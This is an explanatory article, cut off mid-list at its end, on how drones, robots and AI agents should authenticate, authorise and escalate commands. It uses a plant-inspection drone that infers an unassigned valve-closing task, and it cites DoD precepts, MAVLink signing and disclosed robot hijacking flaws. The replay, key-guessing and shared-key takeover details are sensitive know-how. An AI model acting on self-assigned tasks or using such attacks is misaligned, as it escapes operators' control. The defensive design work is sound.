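# How autonomous systems should handle unauthorised commands and tasks they assign themselves

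## The requirement and the two cases it covers

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, driverless vehicles, warehouse robots and software agents (programs that operate other programs on someone's behalf). People assign these systems their tasks, but a system may also receive an order from an unauthorised person or decide for itself that something more needs doing. A common safety requirement is that in both cases the system must seek human help before it acts.

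For example, a drone with a robotic arm might inspect pipes at a chemical plant. Its assigned task is to photograph pipe rack 4, a steel frame that carries pipes across the site. In the first case, the drone receives a message from an unknown sender with a command to open a valve at tank 7. In the second case, no message arrives, but as the drone passes tank 7, its camera records a dark stain under the pipework. Its software interprets the stain as a leak and generates a command to close the valve.

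In both cases, a drone that was only supposed to take photographs ends up with its arm on a valve, but the causes and remedies differ. In the first case, an outsider is trying to use the drone, and a good check on the sender will stop him. That check doesn't help in the second case, because the drone gives itself the task. The drone may be right to act, but the stain could also be rainwater, and shutting a valve on a running line can raise the pressure elsewhere in the plant.

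### The 2021 safety guide

Both cases appear in the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which the department wrote for the people who manage, design and test its uncrewed vehicles and weapons. The guide contains 36 short rules, or "precepts", of which nine are for programme managers, twelve for operation and fifteen for design. It also lists concerns from which a safety analysis can start. Two neighbouring entries are a system that takes orders from unauthorised parties, such as enemy operators or other autonomous systems, and a system that executes an order "based on autonomously derived criteria".

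The first entry fits the message about tank 7 exactly. The second fits the stain less well, because its wording presupposes an order and the glossary does not define the phrase. It would describe a drone whose operator had told it to close any leaking valve and whose software then decided on its own what counts as a leak. The drone in the second case has no order to interpret. Elsewhere in the guide, the Department of Defense comes closer to that situation when it says that a system might cause unintended harm in order to complete its mission. It seems fair to read the second entry as covering tasks that nobody ordered, but a designer who wants them covered would do well to write that down.

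Some military planners now want systems that initiate actions themselves. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. At present, humans initiate them.

The guide addresses the first concern with design precept DSP-2. In its one-sentence form, a system should fulfil only valid commands, and only from its "control entity", the person or software that a commander has authorised to run the system. The commander, or "command entity", is always a human and can transfer or withdraw the authorisation. At the plant, the control entity is the operator, who supervises the drone and gives it routine orders. Human command is above the operator, and is the person or chain of people with authority to approve, refuse or withdraw a task. The drone's controller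 is the part that decides whether to carry out a task.

Under DSP-2, the system accepts commands only from control entities, determines whether each command is valid, and performs only the valid ones. The department describes a valid command as one that the system is "allowed or capable to perform in the current mode", and adds that a system cannot violate its predefined rules. "Allowed and able" is the safer reading, because the drone's arm is physically able to turn a valve even in a mode that forbids it.

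A system that receives an invalid command should recognise that it is invalid, not perform it, report it, and revert to a predefined action. The department's two examples of such an action are doing nothing and failing safe, which means returning to a known safe state in which the system can wait at acceptable risk. If the operator orders valve work while the drone is in a photography-only mode, the drone should detect the conflict, leave the valve alone, send an alert, and do what its designers specified for that event, perhaps hovering in place.

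The rest of DSP-2 concerns who is in charge:

- The system should validate control entities. One operator may run several machines and several operators may share one, but a machine should receive commands from a single authorised entity at a time, if necessary under a set hierarchy.
- The human operator should always be able to revoke authority delegated to the AI.
- Designers should consider giving each machine a unique identifier, so that nobody selects the wrong one by mistake.

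A separate operational precept, OSP-12, covers the transfer of control between operators. The outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming operator confirms receiving all the data needed to run the system.

The four steps in DSP-2 apply to invalid commands, and validity, as the department describes it, depends on the system's mode and rules, whoever sends the command. A stranger's order to open the valve could therefore count as valid if the drone was in a mode for valve work. The drone is still not allowed to accept the order, because the stranger is not a control entity, but DSP-2 does not expressly call for a report of the attempt. Designers have good reason to add one, since an order from a stranger is a more serious warning than an operator's mistake. DSP-2 also does not say who should receive reports.

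No step in DSP-2 applies to the stain at tank 7, because no command comes in. The guide's main tool for this case is the "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which a person or verified software reviews what the system plans to do. The department sets stricter rules for weapons. Under DSP-14, the software may engage only targets that an authorised human has defined beforehand. DSP-4 requires separate messages for arming and firing, each from a distinct action by the control entity. The two messages should not both originate in the launching platform, because a weapon that could send itself both could fire without anyone's order.

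### The rule for weapons

The Department of Defense's policy on armed systems, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, comes closer to requiring a system to ask for help. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete an engagement (its use of force against a target) within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. For the autonomous weapons that need senior review, three top officials must verify that the design meets this condition before formal development begins.

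The area limit is recent. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the earlier text limited engagements only in time. In his reading, the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also called the new requirement for testing and training softer. They once had to "ensure" that weapons behave as required, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

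This clause applies when an assigned task can no longer be done within its limits, not when a stranger gives an order or the system gives itself a new task. If the directive governed inspection drones, the clause would apply when a gust had carried a drone over the plant fence and it could no longer photograph pipe rack 4 from inside the permitted area. A separate paragraph covers interference by unauthorised parties. It requires designers to provide safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity in keeping with the possible consequences, but it does not set out steps for a weapon to follow when it receives a stranger's order.

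Two parts of the clause carry over to the drone: the choice between stopping and asking, and the word "before", which means that a weapon that asks must have its answer before it continues. Ending the engagement without asking also satisfies the clause. However, the department does not treat inaction as the ideal. The directive's glossary explains that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

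DSP-2 is weaker than the common requirement on one point. A drone built to DSP-2 reports the bad command and falls back on its predefined action, and nobody has to reply. Under the common requirement, the drone must ask a person and leave the valve alone until that person decides. The difference is often small with the unknown sender, because refusal is usually the right answer and a reply would only confirm it. The difference is large with the stain, because a report that needs no reply may sit unread while a real leak spreads, and a drone that closes the valve before reporting takes the decision away from the people who know the plant.

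### Which text binds whom

Directive 3000.09 is binding policy for every part of the Department of Defense, whereas the guide's precepts are recommendations. A programme may depart from a precept if it documents the deviation with an engineering rationale, and the official responsible for accepting risk should then review the result. According to its preface, the guide does not alter or supersede the directive. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not mention the paragraph that contains the stop-or-ask clause.

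Neither text binds the chemical plant. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, and the guide covers the department's own purchases. A plant owner can borrow from both, but any obligation to do so would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract, an insurer or a safety regulator.

Projects do not always follow guidance of this kind. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how Pentagon projects follow a different document, a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the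 review, stressed that the document was a memo and not a department instruction. The sample is ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it is a reason not to assume that a system follows DSP-2 merely because DSP-2 exists.

Directive 3000.09, the binding text, is under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the president ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, with the stated aim of AI systems that respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what would offset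 those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. A Senate panel has approved a bill that would put some of these safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists among them supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or terminating, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

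### The terms, applied to the drone

Authentication means checking that a command comes from the source it names and that nobody has altered it on the way. The source may be a person, another machine, a document, a sign, or the system itself. If the message about tank 7 is marked as coming from the operator, authentication tests whether it did. The guide's glossary describes authentication as establishing the "validity" of a message or its originator. This can be confusing, because a genuine message can still contain a command that is not valid in the sense of DSP-2.

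Authorisation means checking that a source may order a particular task at that place and time. A maintenance contractor might have a real account on the plant's network and permission to request photographs, but not to have valves opened. His order to open the valve at tank 7 would pass authentication but fail authorisation. An order from the operator might do the same if human command had closed the area around tank 7 for the day.

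A command is valid if the system is allowed and able to perform it in its current mode. If the operator has full authority over the valve but orders the drone to open it while the arm is locked for flight, the command is genuine and authorised but not valid. The same command may be valid ten minutes later, when the drone has landed and the arm is free.

An inferred task is one that nobody ordered and that the system chose because it seemed to serve its goal. Closing the valve under the stain is an inferred task even if the drone's reasoning is sound, because no person with authority asked for it.

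Escalation means suspending a task and asking human command for a decision. Unlike with a report, the task stays suspended until an answer comes. The guide gives a military example in which a control entity mistakenly requests permission to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity recognises them and refuses. At the plant, the drone would send human command its picture of the stain and the proposal to close the valve, then wait for an answer.

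### The order of checks

DSP-2 puts the check on the sender before the check on validity. With authorisation as a step of its own, and with the system counted as a possible source, one sequence serves for both of the drone's cases:

1. **Source.** The controller establishes where the command claims to come from. For the stain, the source is the drone's own software.
2. **Authentication.** It checks that the claim is true and the command unaltered. The unknown sender's message stops here.
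3. **Authorisation.** It checks that this source may order this task, here and now. The drone's plan to close the valve stops here, because nobody has given the drone authority to order valve work.
4. **Validity.** It checks that the drone is allowed and able to perform the task in its current mode.
5. **Outcome.** The drone performs a command that has passed every check. If any check fails, it leaves the task undone, reports the failure and goes to its predefined action; under the stricter requirement it also escalates, and waits for the answer.

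## Checking who sent a command

The message about tank 7 fails authentication only if the drone can tell its operator's messages from everyone else's. A sender's name in the message doesn't prove who sent it, because a stranger can write any name. Command links therefore rely on a secret that strangers don't have.

### How a shared key proves origin

In the simplest arrangement, the operator's control station and the drone hold the same secret key, a long random number that someone installed in both before the flight. When the operator orders a photograph, the link works like this:

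1. The control station writes the command and adds a timestamp, or the next number from a counter.
2. It feeds the key, the command and the timestamp into a function that returns a short number of fixed length, the message authentication code. A change of one bit in the input produces an unrelated code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to a random key.
3. It sends the command, the timestamp and the code. The key never leaves the station.
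4. The drone runs the same function on what it received, using its own copy of the key. If its result differs from the code in the message, it discards the message.
5. The drone compares the timestamp with that of the last message it accepted from this sender, and discards the message if it is not newer.

The last step stops replay, the reuse of a recorded command. Suppose the operator sent a command on Monday to open the valve at tank 7, and a stranger recorded it. If he sends the recording on Tuesday, the code is correct but the timestamp is a day old. If he changes the timestamp, the code no longer matches, and he can't compute a new one without the key. A person's replies to the drone need the same protection, or a stranger could reuse an old approval.

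None of this hides the command. Anyone in radio range can still read it unless the link also encrypts it.

### Shared keys and digital signatures

With a shared key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one. A drone needs the key to check its orders, so a thief who extracts the key from a captured drone can forge orders in the operator's name. If three control stations share the key, an investigator cannot prove from the drone's log which of them sent an order.

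With digital signatures, the operator signs each command with a private key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key that can't be used for signing. A thief who captures the drone therefore can't use its key to forge commands. Signatures also make it easier to hold operators accountable for their commands, provided that each operator has a separate private key that nobody else can access.

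Signatures use more bandwidth than authentication codes and take longer to check. A signature made with Ed25519, a common modern scheme, takes 64 bytes, whereas the authentication code in the drone protocol described below takes 6. At 50 messages a second, that is 25,600 bits a second against 2,400. The difference hardly matters on Wi-Fi but is significant on a slow long-range radio. On a small flight computer, checking a signature typically takes milliseconds, and checking a code takes a small fraction of a millisecond. Many systems therefore use signatures only at the start of a session, to agree on a temporary shared key for the messages that follow.

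Signatures suit software updates particularly well because updates are rare and every machine gets the same file. Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, protected its updates with fixed key material that anyone could extract from the update files. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442*, a disclosure by a group of security researchers, an attacker could use that material to package altered software that the robot could not distinguish from Unitree's own. The group suggested signatures as a defence. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as apparently affecting all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. At that time, nobody had publicly documented a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge.

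### Message signing in MAVLink 2

MAVLink is a common protocol for messages between drones and their control stations. Its second version offers "message signing", which despite the name uses a shared key and an authentication code. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the project's own documentation, describes 13 bytes that the sender adds to each packet:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
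| Link ID | 8 bits | The channel, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | Time since 1 January 2015, in units of 10 microseconds |
| Signature | 48 bits | The authentication code |

The sender computes the code as follows, where "+" means joining the pieces end to end:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + CRC + link ID + timestamp)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. The secret key is 32 bytes long. The header names the sending system, the payload holds the command, and the CRC is a checksum for catching transmission errors. The calculation covers all three, so someone without the key cannot change the tank number, the sender or the time without making the code invalid.

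The receiver should discard a signed packet in any of these cases:

- The code it computes does not match the one in the packet.
- The timestamp is older than that of the previous packet in the same stream, meaning the same system, component and link ID.
- The timestamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's own.

MAVLink tracks timestamps separately for each link because a packet sent over a slow radio may arrive after a later one sent over Wi-Fi. Under the written rule, receivers reject only older timestamps. Taken literally, this would let an attacker resend the latest packet. Legitimate senders must increase the timestamp by at least one unit per message, so receivers can safely reject equal timestamps too.

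The time check depends on the drone knowing the time, and many small drones start up without a clock. MAVLink recommends that they save the timestamp at least once a minute, start from the saved value, and correct it when they get a GPS fix. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, saves it less often. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot writes the timestamp to its memory card when someone installs a key and again at an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved value is therefore usually as old as the key when the drone restarts. Until the drone learns the correct time, commands that a stranger recorded since the key was installed could pass the time check again.

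Systems can also accept some unsigned packets. MAVLink lets each system choose which ones and suggests, for instance, accepting those sent over a USB cable. PX4 always accepts three kinds of message unsigned: radio status, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. These may come from equipment that does not support signing, and PX4's developers consider them too important for safety to lose. However, anyone with access to the link can fake them.

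### How hard a 48-bit code is to guess

A stranger without the key can still guess the code. A 48-bit code has 2^48 possible values, or about 2.8 × 10^14, so a random forgery succeeds on average once in that many tries. At 1,000 tries a second, this takes about 8,900 years, and the chance of success in a single day is about one in 3.3 million. A 32-bit code would take about 50 days on average to guess at the same rate.

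An attacker who keeps the rest of the packet fixed and never repeats a guess can cut the average to about 4,500 years. One who attacks a thousand drones at once with random guesses can expect his first success after about nine years. However, assuming 1,000 packets a second is generous to the attacker, because the 13-byte signature blocks alone would take up 104,000 bits a second, more than many telemetry radios can carry.

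Guessing the key may be much easier. MAVLink lets a system generate the key from a phrase a user types. If the phrase is eight lower-case letters, there are about 2.1 × 10^11 possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. The attacker needs only one recorded packet to test against and sends nothing to the drone, so no alarm goes off. A key from a random number generator doesn't have this weakness. MAVLink's guidance is also to strip signatures from log files so that attackers cannot collect them there.

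All these figures hold only if nobody finds a mathematical shortcut for breaking the function. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency said AI companies had told it of discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. Designers would be wise to make the algorithm replaceable, since a drone may stay in service longer than its cryptography stays safe.

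### Command links for spacecraft

Spacecraft operators have the same problem, but they cannot reset a lost key over USB. Their standard is the Space Data Link Security protocol, which the CCSDS, a committee of space agencies, published in 2015. The protocol adds a security header and trailer to the existing formats for commands and telemetry. It is also an ISO standard, *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016).

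Like MAVLink, the protocol can use keys shared in advance. *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft specification for a related protocol, describes AES-based authentication codes and a "sequence window" to guard against replayed messages. AES can produce 128-bit codes, which an attacker could not feasibly guess at any rate of attempts.

The sender numbers its messages, and the spacecraft accepts a message only if its number falls within a set range, called the window. This window is the main difference from MAVLink. The method needs no clock, and the range allows for messages that get lost on the way. The European Space Agency notes that the numbers can also help to detect unauthorised messages. Both ends must keep the count through a restart, though, because a spacecraft that lost it would have the same weakness as a drone with an old timestamp.

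Although a standard exists, many older, commercial and small-satellite missions still send commands with no authentication, according to the same draft. *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform* points out that some commercial operators have instead relied on keeping their protocols secret. This protection fails once someone records the signals and works out the format.

### Links with no check

PX4 ships with message signing switched off. To turn it on, the owner must change a setting and install a key over USB. If the owner changes the setting but forgets the key, PX4 still accepts every message.

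In March 2026 this default received an official vulnerability number. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Without signing, anyone who can reach the link can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. *ICSA-26-090-02*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that PX4 recommends signing on every link except USB. CISA knew of no attacks that exploited the flaw.

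Signing may stay off partly because it takes extra work. Developers who use MAVLink's C library must write their own code to install and store keys and to decide which unsigned messages to accept, according to MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*.

Ground robots are affected too. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in. A modified app could also join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator, which breaks DSP-2's rule that only one entity may have control at a time. INCIBE listed no fix. The same article covers a new public database of 255 robot flaws, of which 167 could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. Of the 255 flaws, 127 had a confirmed fix. These figures count published flaws, so they do not measure the share of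 robots that are vulnerable.

### One key for every robot

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take over Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. The weakness was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The robot checked who was connecting, but every unit used the same built-in key, which Makris had published that July. A second flaw let anyone who passed the check run programs with full control of the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that a hijacked robot could then take over others within Bluetooth range without human help.

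Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put the effective strength of the shared key at zero bits. A key's length does not matter once an attacker can read it out of one robot and use it on all the others. They still judged the G1's security architecture to be the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

Unitree was slow to respond. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and in July it indicated that a fix might take years. On 29 September Unitree announced that most fixes were complete, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the vulnerability.

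The evidence on what Unitree has fixed since then is mixed. In a May 2026 announcement on the science news service idw, the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA reported finding a critical Bluetooth flaw in a G1 that allowed complete remote control, and added that the issue "has since been resolved". The announcement does not identify the flaw as the one from 2025. *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, from humanoid.guide, relays a press report that independent researchers had not documented a public patch. Fraunhofer tested the robot itself, so its account deserves more weight.

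A newer attack on the G1's EDU version also suggests that the shared key no longer works on it. Olivier Laflamme, who published the attack in August 2026, used the individual robot's key, which he probably would not have bothered to get if the shared key still worked. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how he got it from Unitree's cloud service, which provided keys without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a software update of 1 September should block the rest of the attack, although Laflamme had not tested it.

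The question remains open for the Go2, B2 and H1. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ten flaws in the Go2, including hard-coded keys and predictable login tokens.

A separate key for each machine limits the damage from a theft. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that each Boston Dynamics Spot has its own key. But Laflamme's attack shows that individual keys are only as safe as where they are stored. PX4 keeps its key in a file on the memory card, which anyone holding the card can read. If a card goes missing at the plant, the owner should install a new key in the drone and in every station that shared the old one.

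### What a failed check should trigger

The drone should drop and log every packet that fails the check, which takes few resources, and carry on photographing. DSP-2 calls for a predefined action after an invalid command, but if that action were landing, a stranger could ground the drone by sending it invalid packets.

Alerts need more care, because an attacker who sends 1,000 bad packets a second would cause 3.6 million alerts an hour if the drone reported each one to the operator. But a drone that never reports failures would hide a real attempt to control the valve. MAVLink lists bad configuration, transport failure, protocol failure and hostile manipulation as possible causes of malformed signed packets, and the drone can partly tell these apart.

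The checksum is the most useful clue. Radio noise usually spoils it, and only about one randomly garbled packet in 65,000 gets past a 16-bit checksum by chance. A packet with a correct checksum and a wrong signature therefore almost certainly comes from a sender that built it properly but lacks the right key. That might be an attacker, or a control station that somebody set up badly. A workable rule for the plant could look like this:

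| Packet (always dropped and logged) | Likely cause | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong checksum | Radio noise | None |
| Correct checksum, missing or wrong signature, routine content | Badly configured station | After 20 in one minute |
| Correct checksum, missing or wrong signature, order to fly, use the arm or change the key | Attempt to take control, or an operator with an old key | At the first packet |
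| Correct signature, timestamp out of order by less than a minute | Delay on the link | None |
| Correct signature, timestamp more than a minute old | Replay or a faulty clock | At the first packet |

The threshold of 20 is a starting value, and the plant should adjust it after a few weeks of logs. Messages that the drone is designed to accept unsigned do not count as failures.

To prevent a flood of alerts, the drone should keep no more than one alert open for each radio receiver and each row of the table. Further packets only raise the count shown in that alert, which closes after ten minutes without another such packet. Three rows can raise alerts, so an attacker who keeps pausing and restarting can cause at most 18 alerts an hour on one receiver. The drone must group alerts by receiver rather than by sender because an attacker can put a new sender's name in every packet. The log also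 needs a limit, so the drone could perhaps record the first hundred packets in full and only count the rest.

QGroundControl, a common control-station program, includes a function for logging signature failures. PX4 silently ignores attempts to change the signing key over the radio, but a designer should at least record them.

Under this rule, when the stranger orders the drone to open the valve at tank 7, the drone immediately sends one alert and continues its work without waiting for a reply.

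### What authentication cannot show

A correct code shows that someone with the key sent the command recently and that nobody has altered it. If a thief has the key, the thief's commands pass every check described above, and the drone raises no alert. The operator may be the only one who can notice them, so the control station should display each command the drone accepts, including those from other stations.

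A genuine sender may still lack the authority to give an order, as when the maintenance contractor orders valve work. An operator who is acting under threat, or who types tank 7 but means tank 1, still produces a valid code.

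## Deciding what a sender may order

To refuse the maintenance contractor's genuine order to open the valve at tank 7, the controller needs a record of the plant's permissions that software can check. The common ways to record permissions are by role, attribute and capability.

### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Under a role-based system, the plant defines a few kinds of user and lists the tasks each kind may order. A new contractor receives the role "maintenance contractor" and every permission that goes with it. Managers can read the list quickly, but the permissions are broad. A contractor who came to check pipe rack 4 in March can still order photographs anywhere on the site in August if nobody has removed his role. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards institute, describes broad role-based permissions as an old problem that AI agents are set to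 make worse, because agents work faster than people and may try unexpected routes to a goal.

Attributes are facts about the sender, the task, the target and the situation, such as place, time and mode. A rule can combine several of them:

allow if the sender is an operator, AND the task is "close valve", AND the area is open, AND the site chief approved it less than 60 minutes ago

Such rules are more precise, but they only work if the facts they rely on are correct. A drone that restarts with an old clock, as PX4 drones can, might treat an expired approval as still valid. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a standard called Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, objects, attributes and policies as one graph and allows an event to trigger a change of policy.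 At the plant, a gas alarm could automatically withdraw permission for all valve work nearby.

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a permitted act. The site chief might issue one like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Close valve |
| Target | Valve at tank 7 |
| Holder | Operator's control station |
| Expires | 10:00 today |
| Uses | One |

The drone checks this token by verifying the signature and comparing the order with the token's contents, so it needs neither a list of users nor a connection to the plant's network. Inside a single computer, the operating system can do this without signatures by keeping capabilities where programs can't alter them. However, managers can't see who may do what unless they keep a record of every token. A thief can also use a copied token unless it is tied to a key that only the rightful holder has.

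A plant can combine these methods. The role determines who may receive a token, the attributes set the token's limits, and the token carries the resulting permissions to the drone.

### A policy for the drone

The table below is a small policy for three people at the plant. The site chief is human command.

| Task | Operator | Contractor | Site chief | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Area open. The contractor also needs a current work permit that names the equipment |
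| Open or close a valve | With the site chief's approval | No | Yes | Area open. The approval names the valve and the action, and is less than 60 minutes old |
| Close or reopen an area | No | No | Yes | None |
| Stop the current task | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The drone refuses any task that is not in the table. Three commands show how the policy works:

1. At 10:05 the contractor requests photographs of pipe rack 4. The area is open, and his work permit names the rack and runs until 16:00. The drone accepts.
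2. At 10:20 the contractor orders the drone to open the valve at tank 7. His role does not include valve work, so the drone refuses without looking at the conditions.
3. At 14:00 the operator orders the drone to close the same valve, and attaches an approval that the site chief gave at 9:00. The role and the valve are right, but the approval is five hours old. The drone leaves the valve alone and asks the site chief for a new approval.

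A policy based only on roles would have let the third command through. In five hours a crew may have started work on the pipe behind the valve. The 60-minute limit is only an example, and the plant should set its own according to how quickly conditions change.

Leaving the drone's mode to the later validity check, rather than adding it to the table as a condition, makes the log clearer because it separates unauthorised orders from authorised orders that the drone's mode rules out. The operator can repeat an authorised order once the arm is free, but an unauthorised order needs a new approval or a different sender.

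### When several people have authority

Both the operator and the site chief may order valve work, so the drone could receive conflicting authorised orders. DSP-2 allows only one authorised entity at a time, so the drone needs a record of who currently has control, separate from the policy table. While the operator has control, the site chief either sends his order through the operator or takes control first. The contractor never has control, and his requests go through a scheduling program that the operator runs.

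Orders to stop deserve an exception. For test ranges and training, the Department of Defense suggests considering whether several operators should be able to cease fire or abort. The plant's policy lets all three people order a stop, because a mistaken stop usually requires only a few minutes of inspection, while a mistaken valve order could release chemicals.

Control also has to pass from one operator to another, for instance at the end of a shift. OSP-12 sets out the handover in this order:

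1. If the operators are in different places, they establish two-way communication.
2. The outgoing operator sends the necessary data and keeps control until the incoming operator confirms receiving it.
3. The outgoing operator sends a message telling the incoming one to take control.

If the last message in a handover between drone operators is lost, the outgoing operator may believe he has handed over control while his colleague is still waiting. A designer can prevent this by using the drone's own record to determine who is in control. The drone would obey the outgoing operator until it had authenticated messages from both, then change the record in a single step and notify them.

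The department recognises that a faulty control station may be unable to hand over control, in which case another operator may have to take over. The plant should require the site chief's approval for this. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen key could jam the operator's station and then claim control as the replacement operator.

DSP-4 also requires separate messages for arming and firing, to guard against a single slip or fault setting off something irreversible. The weapon should act on the two messages only in the proper sequence, and the system should be able to determine the order in which the control entity issued them. DSP-10 extends the two-message requirement to safety-significant commands in general.

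Valve work at the plant would reasonably count as safety-significant. The operator would first send "prepare to close the valve at tank 7" and then "close the valve at tank 7". If he typed tank 7 but meant tank 1, the second step would catch the mistake only if he had to enter the tank number again, rather than just press a button marked "OK". The department also suggests considering a time limit for such commands, so the first message might lapse after 30 seconds. The rule offers little protection against a person or program that can send both messages.

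### The confused deputy

People often give orders through a program, which may have wider permissions than they do. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong, using what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and could choose the file where it stored debugging information. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place to store his debugging information. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

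Hardy considered several repairs:

- The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to store their output there.
- It could refuse to write customers' output to its own directory, but some people might have legitimate access to that directory.
- It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared.

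Tymshare then gave the compiler a way to state whose authority it was using for each file. This helped, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the method covered only permissions for files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it had authority from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart.

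The drone's scheduling program could fail in the same way. The contractor uses it to request photographs, and the operator uses it for valve work. Suppose the request form has a field for a routine to run before the photograph, such as switching on a lamp, and the contractor enters the routine that opens the valve at tank 7. If the program has a current approval from one of the operator's jobs, it may attach that approval and send the order under its own name. The drone would then open the valve, because the message is genuine, the sender has permission for valve work and the approval is current.

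Capabilities address this by combining the name of a thing with the permission to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has its own capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't pass one on. At the plant, the contractor would submit his own token, which covers photographs of pipe rack 4. The scheduling program would attach it to every command in his request, and the drone would reject the valve routine because the token doesn't cover it.

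Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proves that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, so capabilities are more than another notation for the same permissions. However, capabilities only help if the program uses the right one for each request. A scheduling program that attached the operator's valve token to the contractor's request would be a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler was. The program is safer if it stores no valve tokens and the operator supplies one with each valve job.

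### Passing authority to agents

A person who gives a task to an AI agent also has to give it some authority, and the agent may pass part of the task to a second agent. South and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party contacted by such an agent should be able to verify that the agent is an AI, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the actions in question.

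Suppose the site chief asks a planning agent to find out whether tank 7 is leaking and to close the valve if it is. The planning agent gives the photography to an imaging agent. Their permissions might look like this:

| Holder | May order | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Site chief | Photography and valve work across the plant | He leaves the post |
| Planning agent | Photographs of tank 7, closing its valve | 16:00 |
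| Imaging agent | Photographs of tank 7 | 14:00 |

Each step narrows the authority. If P₁ is the set of acts the site chief may order, P₂ the set he grants to the planning agent and P₃ the set it grants to the imaging agent, the drone should accept from the imaging agent only acts in all three sets:

permitted acts = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

The earliest expiry time applies to the whole chain. An attacker who takes over the imaging agent can order more photographs of tank 7, but he can't operate the valve, even if he makes the agent issue itself a broader permission. If such permissions took effect, any agent in the chain could undo the limits that others had set.

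An agent should also start with less authority than the person it works for. According to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

Cryptography can enforce the narrowing. One method is a kind of token called a macaroon, which uses the same sort of authentication code as the drone's command link:

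1. The site chief's station writes "tank 7, photographs or closing the valve, until 16:00" and computes a code from this text with a secret key that it shares with the drone. It gives the text and the code to the planning agent.
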